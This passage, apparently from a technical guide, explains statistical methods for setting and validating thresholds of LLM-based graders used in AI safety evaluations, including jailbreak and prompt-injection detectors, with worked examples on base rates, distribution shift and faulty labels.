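The grader has to be finished before the evaluator uses the labelled set to choose the threshold. Suppose there are 99 negatives and the limit on false positives is 1%, so the evaluator sets the threshold just above the highest-scoring negative. The evaluator then reads that negative and adds a sentence to the grader's prompt that lowers its score without affecting any other item. Applying the rule again puts the threshold just above what used to be the second-highest score. New negatives will exceed that threshold 2% of the time on average, double the limit.

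Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the grader, collecting fresh negatives, setting the threshold on those, and repeating the process after any change to the model or prompt. Kotte proves that an evaluator can combine several scores into one without losing the guarantee, as long as the rule for combining them is chosen using other data.

Cross-conformal methods avoid setting items aside for tuning. They divide the negatives into folds and, for each fold, tune a version of the grader on the other folds. Each version scores the new item and ranks it against the negatives in the fold that version did not see. The ranking in any one fold is valid by itself, but pooling the folds roughly doubles the error rate that can be guaranteed. With 1,000 negatives in five folds and a nominal limit of 5%, the provable limit is about 10.8%, although the actual rate is usually closer to 5%. If only the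 threshold is being fitted, this weaker guarantee is unnecessary, because the order-statistic rule already uses every negative without loosening the limit.

The labelled items also have to be a fair sample. If reviewers look for failures only among responses that the grader has flagged, the labelled set will contain none of the failures the grader missed. The lowest score among the known failures will then be too high, and the bound on misses will be wrong. Related items are also a problem because they aren't independent. A simple remedy is to draw one item at random from each group and use the number of groups as n. The lowest average miss rate that a jailbreak test built on 40 requests can support is then 2.4%.

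### Emails with only eleven different scores

Bista and colleagues tested the order-statistic rule on public collections of phishing, spam and legitimate emails. Three graders scored each email: a fine-tuned BERT classifier, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The team set a 1% limit on false positives and compared thresholds chosen on an ordinary validation set with thresholds chosen by applying the order-statistic rule to 2,000 separate legitimate emails.

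| Grader | Distinct scores | False positives, ordinary threshold | Sensitivity | False positives, order-statistic rule | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

For Claude, the rule cut the false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% but lowered sensitivity by six percentage points. The ordinary threshold was so far over the 1% limit probably because the top 1% of validation scores ended in the middle of a large block of equal scores, and the ordinary method flagged the whole block. Optimism from a small sample can't explain the excess. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so a threshold with a true false-positive rate of 4% would have flagged about 68 of them, while the limit allows 17.

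If so, most of the improvement comes from counting ties correctly, and an evaluator could get it by checking how many validation emails the threshold flags. The safety margin in the order-statistic rule is only one email in 2,001. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary threshold chosen with full knowledge of the test labels could match theirs exactly.

Ties also explain GPT-4o's large loss of sensitivity. Two neighbouring thresholds had false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1.5%, so the rule had to use the one at 0.1% to stay within the 1% limit. Breaking ties at random raised sensitivity to 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw, so the same email could get different verdicts on different days. Averaging scores over several runs worked better. With one run at a non-zero temperature, which makes the model's output vary, GPT-4o gave 33 distinct scores and a sensitivity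 of 28.5%. Averaging three such runs gave 105 distinct scores and a sensitivity of 73.2%, with false positives still at about 0.5%.

These were emails, not AI outputs, but coarse safety scores such as StrongREJECT's will cause the same trouble.

The number of negatives also matters. When the team used only 100 legitimate emails to set BERT's threshold, the false-positive rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so some thresholds produced rates above the limit. They recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate emails.

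### Certifying a prompt instead of a threshold

Learn-then-Test doesn't need ordered candidates, so it can also choose among prompts for a yes/no grader. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) tried this on graders that block prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack the model that reads it.

An automatic optimiser wrote 20 prompts using only training data. The team then tested all 20 on separate labelled items, with a δ of 10% shared between them, and certified those whose upper limit on the miss rate was below the target. Of the certified prompts, they kept the one that let through the largest number of harmless inputs. They repeated this in 12 settings, combining two grader models, two datasets and targets of 10%, 20% and 30%.

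Every certified prompt stayed within its target on the test items. In four of the 12 settings, no prompt qualified for certification, and three of those were at the 10% target. The smaller dataset had 149 attacks for certification. By the binomial calculation, a prompt could miss at most five (3.4%) and still qualify at 10%. A single prompt chosen in advance could have missed nine. Writing more prompts gives the evaluator more to choose from but makes each one harder to certify.

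The team's other method, CRISP, repeatedly rewrites prompts in response to the certification results. That would normally break the guarantee, for the same reason that editing a prompt after reading its errors would. CRISP limits this problem by ensuring that the search receives only coarse results, which count toward a fixed limit. The search stops when it reaches that limit.

CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 settings, but some of these prompts blocked many harmless inputs. With GPT-4o-mini on the larger dataset, its prompt for the 10% target let through only 58% of harmless inputs, compared with 86% at the 30% target. A prompt from the fixed list of 20 let through 84% at the same 10% target, so the strict target alone doesn't explain the drop.

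To check the guarantee, the team ran CRISP on 50 random splits of the larger dataset with a target miss rate of 20%. It certified nothing on one split and stayed within the target on the other 49, with an average miss rate of 9%. The guarantee allowed about five violations, so the bound was conservative here. Exchangeability is a safe assumption in this test because all 50 splits came from one dataset.

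### Limiting the accuracy lost by a cheaper grader

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sets a confidence threshold for Jev, the commercial model tested on alignment benchmarks earlier. Jev decides which of two responses is better, but when its confidence is below the threshold, the more expensive GPT-6 Astra decides instead, as in Burleigh's cascade. A lower threshold saves money but may reduce accuracy, and the team allowed a loss of at most two percentage points compared with using GPT-6 Astra for every comparison.

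They compared two rules for choosing the cheapest acceptable threshold. The point rule accepts a threshold if the measured loss is at most two points. The lower-bound rule also subtracts a margin for sampling error:

mean difference − 1.645 × standard deviation / √n ≥ −0.02

The difference for each item is −1 if only GPT-6 is right, +1 if only the combined system is right, and 0 otherwise. On one set of 100 labelled pairs, the combined system lost exactly two points at a threshold of 0.9, so that threshold passed the point rule. The lower bound on the difference was −4.3 points, so the lower-bound rule gave a higher threshold of 0.95, where the measured loss was zero.

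The team then drew 2,000 random labelled sets from 1,850 pairs, chose a threshold on each and tested it on the remaining pairs. The point rule lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws, however many labels it used, because it always picks the cheapest threshold that seems to be within the limit, and that threshold is usually right at the limit. With 96 labels, the lower-bound rule lost more than two points in about 5% of draws. Choosing a separate threshold for each of the two benchmarks in the pool reduced this to 0.6%.

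The lower-bound rule still doesn't give a guarantee like Learn-then-Test's, because it relies on a normal approximation that breaks down when losses are rare. If the combined system has no losses or gains on 100 items, the standard deviation is zero and the threshold passes with no margin, even though the true loss could be as high as 3 points. An exact binomial test would need 149 items without a loss to show, with 95% confidence, that the loss rate is at most 2%.

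In a live test on two new sets of pairs, the rule set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, and the combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly on both sets. But Jev was much less accurate than GPT-6 on these pairs, so the system passed 74% of them to GPT-6 and saved only about a quarter of the cost.

### When no useful threshold qualifies

An evaluator can always meet a limit on misses by flagging everything, or a limit on false positives by flagging nothing, but may be unable to meet both at once. The BERT classifier that Kezins and colleagues trained needs a threshold of 0.13 to support their bound on misses, and at that threshold it flags 59% of harmless items. If the evaluator also wants a false positive rate below 10%, no threshold meets both limits, and the evaluator needs a better grader or more labelled failures.

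Another option is to let the grader abstain and send uncertain items to people. Kotte calculates how often it has to do so. If the grader is wrong on a share μ of all items and the evaluator will accept errors on at most a share α of the verdicts it keeps, it must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the items. The formula describes the best possible case, in which every item sent to people is one that the grader would have got wrong.

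The leaderboard grader in the first confusion table disagreed with people on 66 of 600 responses, or 11%. To lower that rate to 5% among the verdicts it keeps, it would have to hand over at least 38 responses, or 6.3%. If all 38 were errors, 28 errors would remain among the other 562 verdicts, or 5%. In practice it would have to hand over more, because some verdicts with low confidence scores are correct.

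Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error target, on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. At strict targets, he could certify a threshold for only 51 to 80 of them, depending on the statistical bound. Tighter bounds helped a little, but the main obstacle was the models' high error rates. On seven of the eight datasets, the average error was between 33% and 80%, so a 10% target would have required discarding at least 26% to 78% of the outputs. An evaluator can estimate this minimum before collecting a large labelled set, by measuring the grader's overall error rate on a small one and putting it into the formula.

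## What happens on new models, attacks and base rates

Cross-validation and the guarantees in the previous section both assume that new responses come from the same source as the labelled ones. In practice the source changes as developers release new models and attackers find new kinds of jailbreak. The proportion of failures can change too, since a grader tuned on a test set where half the responses are failures may later monitor traffic where almost none are. A threshold that matches its cross-validated result on the old source can do much worse on the new one.

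### Leaving out a whole source

Cross-validation with random folds can't show whether a threshold will work on new models. If a labelled set contains responses from four models, nearly every fold will contain all four, so each threshold is tested only on models whose responses helped to choose it.

In leave-one-group-out cross-validation, each fold contains all the responses from one group, such as a model. With four models, the evaluator chooses a threshold on the responses from three, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this until each model has been left out once. The groups can also be attack families or whole benchmarks, depending on what will be new when the grader is in use. Keeping all responses to a prompt in one fold tests the grader on new prompts, but still on familiar models and attacks.

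Guo and colleagues made the test progressively harder in this way when choosing a question for Jev. They used 1,360 responses to the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, each rated by five people. They picked the question that agreed best with the human labels on part of the data and measured its kappa on the rest. The gain is over the benchmark's own grader in the first two rows and over Jev's generic question in the last. On StrongREJECT, the generic question agreed with people almost exactly as well as the benchmark's grader did.

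| What was new in the test | Gain in kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 0.055 | 0.008 to 0.096 |
| Prompts | 0.046 | −0.024 to 0.090 |
| The whole benchmark (HarmBench) | 0.000 | −0.020 to 0.021 |

The chosen question looks like a real improvement when responses are shuffled individually. But the gain could be zero when all responses to the same prompt are kept together, and there is no gain on another benchmark. The same question won in all 20 random splits by prompt, so a choice can be stable within one benchmark and still fail to help on another. Guo and colleagues think the question suited StrongREJECT's definition of a failure, which counts any substantive help.

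A new source can also make the ranking worse. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of ethical choices in text-based games, Jev's AUROC was 0.918 on one set of games and 0.851 on games outside that set, a drop of 0.067 (interval 0.016 to 0.122). Refitting the threshold can't recover this loss. On a privacy benchmark, by contrast, AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.912 when the cases switched to European data-protection law, although the interval for that change includes zero.

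### One grader on four models' responses

The StrongREJECT responses come from four models, so they also show how much results for individual models can differ from the pooled result. The benchmark's own grader is GPT-4o-mini with the StrongREJECT rubric. The table gives each grader's kappa with the human labels at a threshold of 0.5.

| Model that wrote the responses | Responses | Failures | Jev | GPT-4o-mini |
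|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 500 | 188 | 0.874 | 0.820 |
| GPT-3.5 | 491 | 91 | 0.668 | 0.790 |
| GPT-4 | 112 | 9 | 0.731 | 0.537 |
| Llama-2-70B | 257 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| All four | 1,360 | 290 | 0.809 | 0.811 |

GPT-4o-mini and Jev agree with people equally well when the responses from all models are pooled. On GPT-3.5's responses alone, Jev is worse by 0.121 (interval 0.034 to 0.205). Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Jev because of the pooled result would therefore give a worse grader for GPT-3.5 and probably a slightly better one for Dolphin-Mixtral.

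Optimism can't explain the gap, because nobody fitted the threshold of 0.5 to these labels. The base rate can't explain it either, because both graders scored the same GPT-3.5 responses. Failures are half as common in those responses as in Dolphin-Mixtral's, which tends to lower kappa for both graders.

Choosing a new threshold for GPT-3.5's responses barely helps. The best threshold, chosen on those same responses, was 0.85, and it raised Jev's kappa only to 0.688. Cross-validating the threshold on these responses gave a kappa of 0.651, slightly worse than leaving the threshold at 0.5. An evaluator who labelled several hundred responses from the new model and refitted the threshold would therefore have gained nothing.

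This may seem odd, because the two graders rank GPT-3.5's responses about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.928 for Jev and 0.938 for GPT-4o-mini. But AUROC averages over every threshold, and verdicts depend on only one. Take 100 failures and 400 negatives, and two invented graders:

- Grader A scores 80 of the failures above every negative and mixes the other 20 at random among the negatives.
- Grader B scores every failure above 320 of the negatives but mixes the failures at random with the remaining 80.

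Graders A and B both have an AUROC of 0.90. At its best threshold, grader A misses 20 failures and has no false positives, for a kappa of 0.86. At its best threshold, grader B catches every failure but has 80 false positives, for a kappa of 0.62. No threshold gives B a kappa as high as A's, because B's errors are all near the top of its ranking, where the threshold has to be set when failures are rare.

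Jev leads by 0.194 in the GPT-4 row, but that row has nine failures, too few to establish much. Jev's interval runs from 0.430 to 0.943, and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.267 to 0.825.

Having few groups, such as models, is a separate problem from having few labelled responses in each. To predict Jev's kappa on a fifth model, an evaluator could treat the three reported values as a random sample of models. Their mean is 0.76, and the usual 95% interval for that mean runs from 0.50 to kappa's maximum of 1. Only labels from more models would narrow this interval much, because the difference between Dolphin-Mixtral and GPT-3.5 is far larger than the sampling error that more labels from the same models would reduce.

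Leaving out one model at a time is also a weak test of how a threshold will perform on new requests. The 1,360 responses answer only 39 prompts, so the left-out model probably answered many of the same prompts as the others. If both the model and the requests will be new, the evaluator has to leave out some prompts too and test only on the left-out model's responses to them, which makes each test even smaller.

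### Six jailbreak graders on two sets of attacks

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six graders on two human-labelled sets with different attacks. One, HarmBench, has its own classifier. The other five (JailbreakBench, JailbreakRadar, StrongREJECT, JADES and JailMeter) are prompts and procedures for a general-purpose language model. Mu ran all five on the same Qwen model, so differences between them come from the method rather than the model.

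The first set, JailbreakQR, has 400 responses from four models to five kinds of attack. The second, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of attack and leaves out explicit refusals. Only one attack, PAIR, appears in both.

JADES did best on both sets, with an accuracy of 92.3% on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva. It divides a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each one. StrongREJECT came second on both sets, at 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench came third. JailbreakBench's grader, which gives a single overall verdict, had the lowest F1 on JailbreakQR, at 81.2%, and scored 69.6% on JailMeter-Eva.

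The top-ranked graders kept their order on a nearly new set of attacks, which is encouraging for anyone choosing among these graders. Mu also kept each scoring grader's published threshold, such as 0.25 for JADES, instead of fitting new ones. JADES's developers built JailbreakQR, so the result on JailMeter-Eva, which another team built, is stronger evidence for JADES.

Mu aimed to measure consistency across attack families but reported results only for each dataset as a whole. A grader could do well overall and still miss nearly every successful jailbreak from one family. Even a breakdown by family would be imprecise, because JailMeter-Eva has only 73 successful jailbreaks, about nine per family. If a grader caught eight of nine, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 56% to 98%.

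### When failures become rarer

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 whatever the base rate. If half of 10,000 responses are failures, it flags 4,000 failures and 500 non-failures, so 89% of its flags are correct. If only 2% are failures, it flags 160 of the 200 failures and 980 of the 9,800 non-failures. Only 14% of its flags are then correct, and a reviewer has to read about seven flagged responses to find one failure.

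| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 89% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 89% | 47% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 2% | 90% | 14% | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Accuracy rises as the other measures fall, because this grader classifies negatives more accurately than failures and there are more of them. These measures can't be carried over from a labelled set to a source with a different base rate, but sensitivity and specificity can, provided the failures and negatives are of the same kind as before.

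In Mu's results, JADES's F1 was lower on JailMeter-Eva (89.3%) than on JailbreakQR (92.5%) because the base rate was lower. Only 22% of JailMeter-Eva's responses were successful jailbreaks, compared with about 53% in JailbreakQR, so JADES's precision fell from about 94.5% to 87%. The published rates imply that its sensitivity was slightly higher on JailMeter-Eva (91.8% against about 90.5%), and so was its specificity (96.1% against 94.2%). StrongREJECT shows the same pattern. Mu concludes that responses without an explicit refusal are harder to classify, but harder responses don't explain the lower F1 of these two graders.

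The best threshold for F1 also moves with the base rate. In the earlier example of 20 failures and 180 negatives, an evaluator who expects a base rate of 2% can keep the same sensitivity and specificity at each threshold and recalculate F1 for the new mix:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | F1 at a 10% base rate | F1 at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 90% | 15.0% | 0.55 | 0.19 |
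| 0.60 | 70% | 3.3% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 45% | 0.6% | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The best threshold is now 0.80 instead of 0.60. The calculation requires no new labels, but it depends heavily on the few negatives with high scores. At 0.80, only one of the 180 negatives is a false positive, a rate of 0.6% with a 95% interval of 0.1% to 3.1%. If the true rate were 3.1%, F1 at this threshold would be about 0.30.

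### Correcting the failure rate

Evaluators often report the share of responses that the grader flags as the model's failure rate. This is wrong whenever false positives and misses don't cancel. The flagged share is made up of failures that the grader catches and negatives that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − failure rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the failure rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s:

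failure rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader above flags 20% of responses, the corrected failure rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 14.3%.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. Suppose the evaluator measured specificity on the same items used to choose the threshold and got 0.93 instead of the true 0.90. The corrected failure rate would be 0.13/0.73, or 17.8%, which is about a quarter too high. Overstating the grader's specificity makes the model look less safe because the formula subtracts too few false positives. The evaluator should therefore use error rates measured on held-out items.

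In this example, a one-point error in specificity moves the corrected rate by about 1.2 points, while a one-point error in sensitivity moves it by only 0.2. This helps, because optimism mostly affects sensitivity when failures are rare. But the rarer failures are, the more precisely the evaluator needs to know the specificity. If 2% of responses are failures and the true specificity is 0.90, an estimate of 0.91 gives a corrected rate of 3.4%, and an estimate of 0.89 gives 0.6%. A slightly lower estimate can make the corrected rate negative.

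Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and add a confidence interval. The interval's standard error combines three sources of sampling error:

SE² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

p is the share of the n graded responses that were flagged, and θ is the corrected failure rate. q₀ is the specificity, measured on m₀ labelled negatives, and q₁ is the sensitivity, measured on m₁ labelled failures. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments to the counts, much like those in Wilson's formula.

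With 10,000 graded responses, 180 labelled negatives and 20 labelled failures, the 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from 7.9% to 21.8%. An interval that ignored the grader's errors would run from 19.2% to 20.8% and miss the corrected rate. Grading more responses would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 200 labels. About two thirds of it comes from the specificity estimate, even though negatives outnumber failures nine to one. Labelling 100 of each instead would widen the interval by about 13%.

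### Whether the error rates stay the same

The correction assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new responses as on the labelled ones, though the failure rate can differ. Lee and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because the evaluator uses the same grader and prompt on both sets.

They compare it with a simpler correction, used in a method called prediction-powered inference, that adds the average difference between label and verdict to the flagged share. The example grader flags 45% of a labelled set that is half failures, so this correction adds 5 points. If the grader then flags 20% of new responses, the correction gives 25%, but the true failure rate is 14.3%. The formula with sensitivity and specificity gives the correct rate because it doesn't depend on the base rate of the labelled set.

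But using the same grader and prompt doesn't guarantee the same error rates. Jev's question and threshold were identical for all four StrongREJECT models, yet its agreement with people varied widely between them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or type of prompt could affect the grader differently in different datasets. They suggest measuring the error rates separately for, say, short and long responses, though this splits an already small set of labels.

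In their own test on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But in each trial they split one set of votes at random into a labelled part and a test part, so the error rates in the two parts could differ only by chance. The test therefore doesn't show how well the intervals work when error rates differ systematically.

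A safer approach is to label a random sample of the new responses. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes grading every response, having people label a random subset, and using those labels to correct the average of the grader's predictions. Because the evaluator chooses the subset at random, the corrected average is valid even if the grader predicts the labels badly, though it is less precise. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues on empathic communication, in which agreement between experts and a language model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a response. With differences that large, error rates measured on one mix of responses could be badly wrong for another.

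The random sample can also be more precise. The table compares three ways to use 200 human labels when the true failure rate is 14.3% and the example grader has scored 10,000 new responses.

| Use of 200 labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Measure the grader's error rates on an older set, then correct the flagged share | 3.5 points |
| Label 200 random new responses and ignore the grader | 2.5 points |
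| Label 200 random new responses and combine them with the grader's verdicts | 2.0 points |

Ignoring the grader works better than applying the correction because this grader isn't accurate enough. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven language models they tested on Chatbot Arena, although a stronger grader or an easier task can reverse the result. The last row follows from Kim's formula. The grader can reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by at most a fraction equal to the squared correlation between its verdicts and the labels, which is 0.375 here.

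The correction based on older labels is still useful when nobody can label the new responses, for example because they are confidential or arrive faster than people can read them. The evaluator should then at least try several plausible values for specificity and report how much the estimated failure rate changes.

### When the labels are wrong

Every method so far treats the reference labels as correct. If the labels contain a consistent mistake, it appears in every fold, so cross-validation doesn't detect it, and the threshold that best reproduces the mistake gets the best held-out result.

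AbstentionBench tests whether a model declines questions it shouldn't answer, such as ones with no known answer. In Guo and colleagues' version, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, labelled the responses and marked 146 of 150 as failures. The best of Jev's questions had an F1 of 0.702 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1.000 with a cross-validated threshold.

GPT-4o then labelled the same kind of responses using the benchmark's official prompt. Its labels agreed with Qwen's at a kappa of only 0.05, or 0.19 on questions that the model should answer. Jev's generic question ranked the responses with an AUROC of 0.969 against Qwen's labels but only 0.796 against GPT-4o's. The perfect F1 therefore shows that Jev can reproduce Qwen's labels, which agree little with another grader's.

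A kappa of 0.05 means that Qwen's labels barely help predict which responses GPT-4o would call negative. The two graders could still have agreed on most responses. If each had marked 146 of the 150 responses as failures at random, they would have agreed on 95% of them and had a kappa of about zero. Because there are only four negatives, the few disputed labels determine the specificity and the AUROC.

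A faulty label can also make a harmful change to a grader look like an improvement. On the sycophancy benchmark where Jev ranked responses barely better than chance, the official label records whether the answer is wrong, not whether the model gave in to the user. Showing Jev the correct answer raised its AUROC on these labels from 0.540 to 0.941. Guo and colleagues then relabelled the responses by whether the model had moved towards the user's suggestion, and on the new labels the same change lowered Jev's AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288. These last two figures are rough because only 15 of the 150 responses were failures under the new labels. Cross-validation on the official labels would still have favoured the change.

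Random labelling mistakes cause a different problem by making a grader look less sensitive than it is. Suppose a perfect grader scores 10,000 responses, 200 of them failures, and labellers wrongly mark 1% of the 9,800 negatives as failures. The labelled failures now include 98 that aren't failures, so the grader's measured sensitivity is 200/298, or 67%. An evaluator might then lower the threshold to catch the "missed" failures, which would add only false alarms.

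Disagreement among labellers helps locate such items. Three people labelled each of 578 responses from HarmBench. Jev matched the majority on 95.7% of the 465 responses where all three agreed, and on 70.8% of the 113 where they were split. Reporting the two groups separately shows how much of the apparent error falls on responses that people also find hard to judge.

Guo and colleagues found most of the faulty labels by reading responses where Jev disagreed with the label. This is an efficient way to search, but like the relabelling for the leaderboard grader, it can't find mistakes that the grader and the labels share. To find those, people also need to relabel a random sample without seeing the grader's verdict or the original label.
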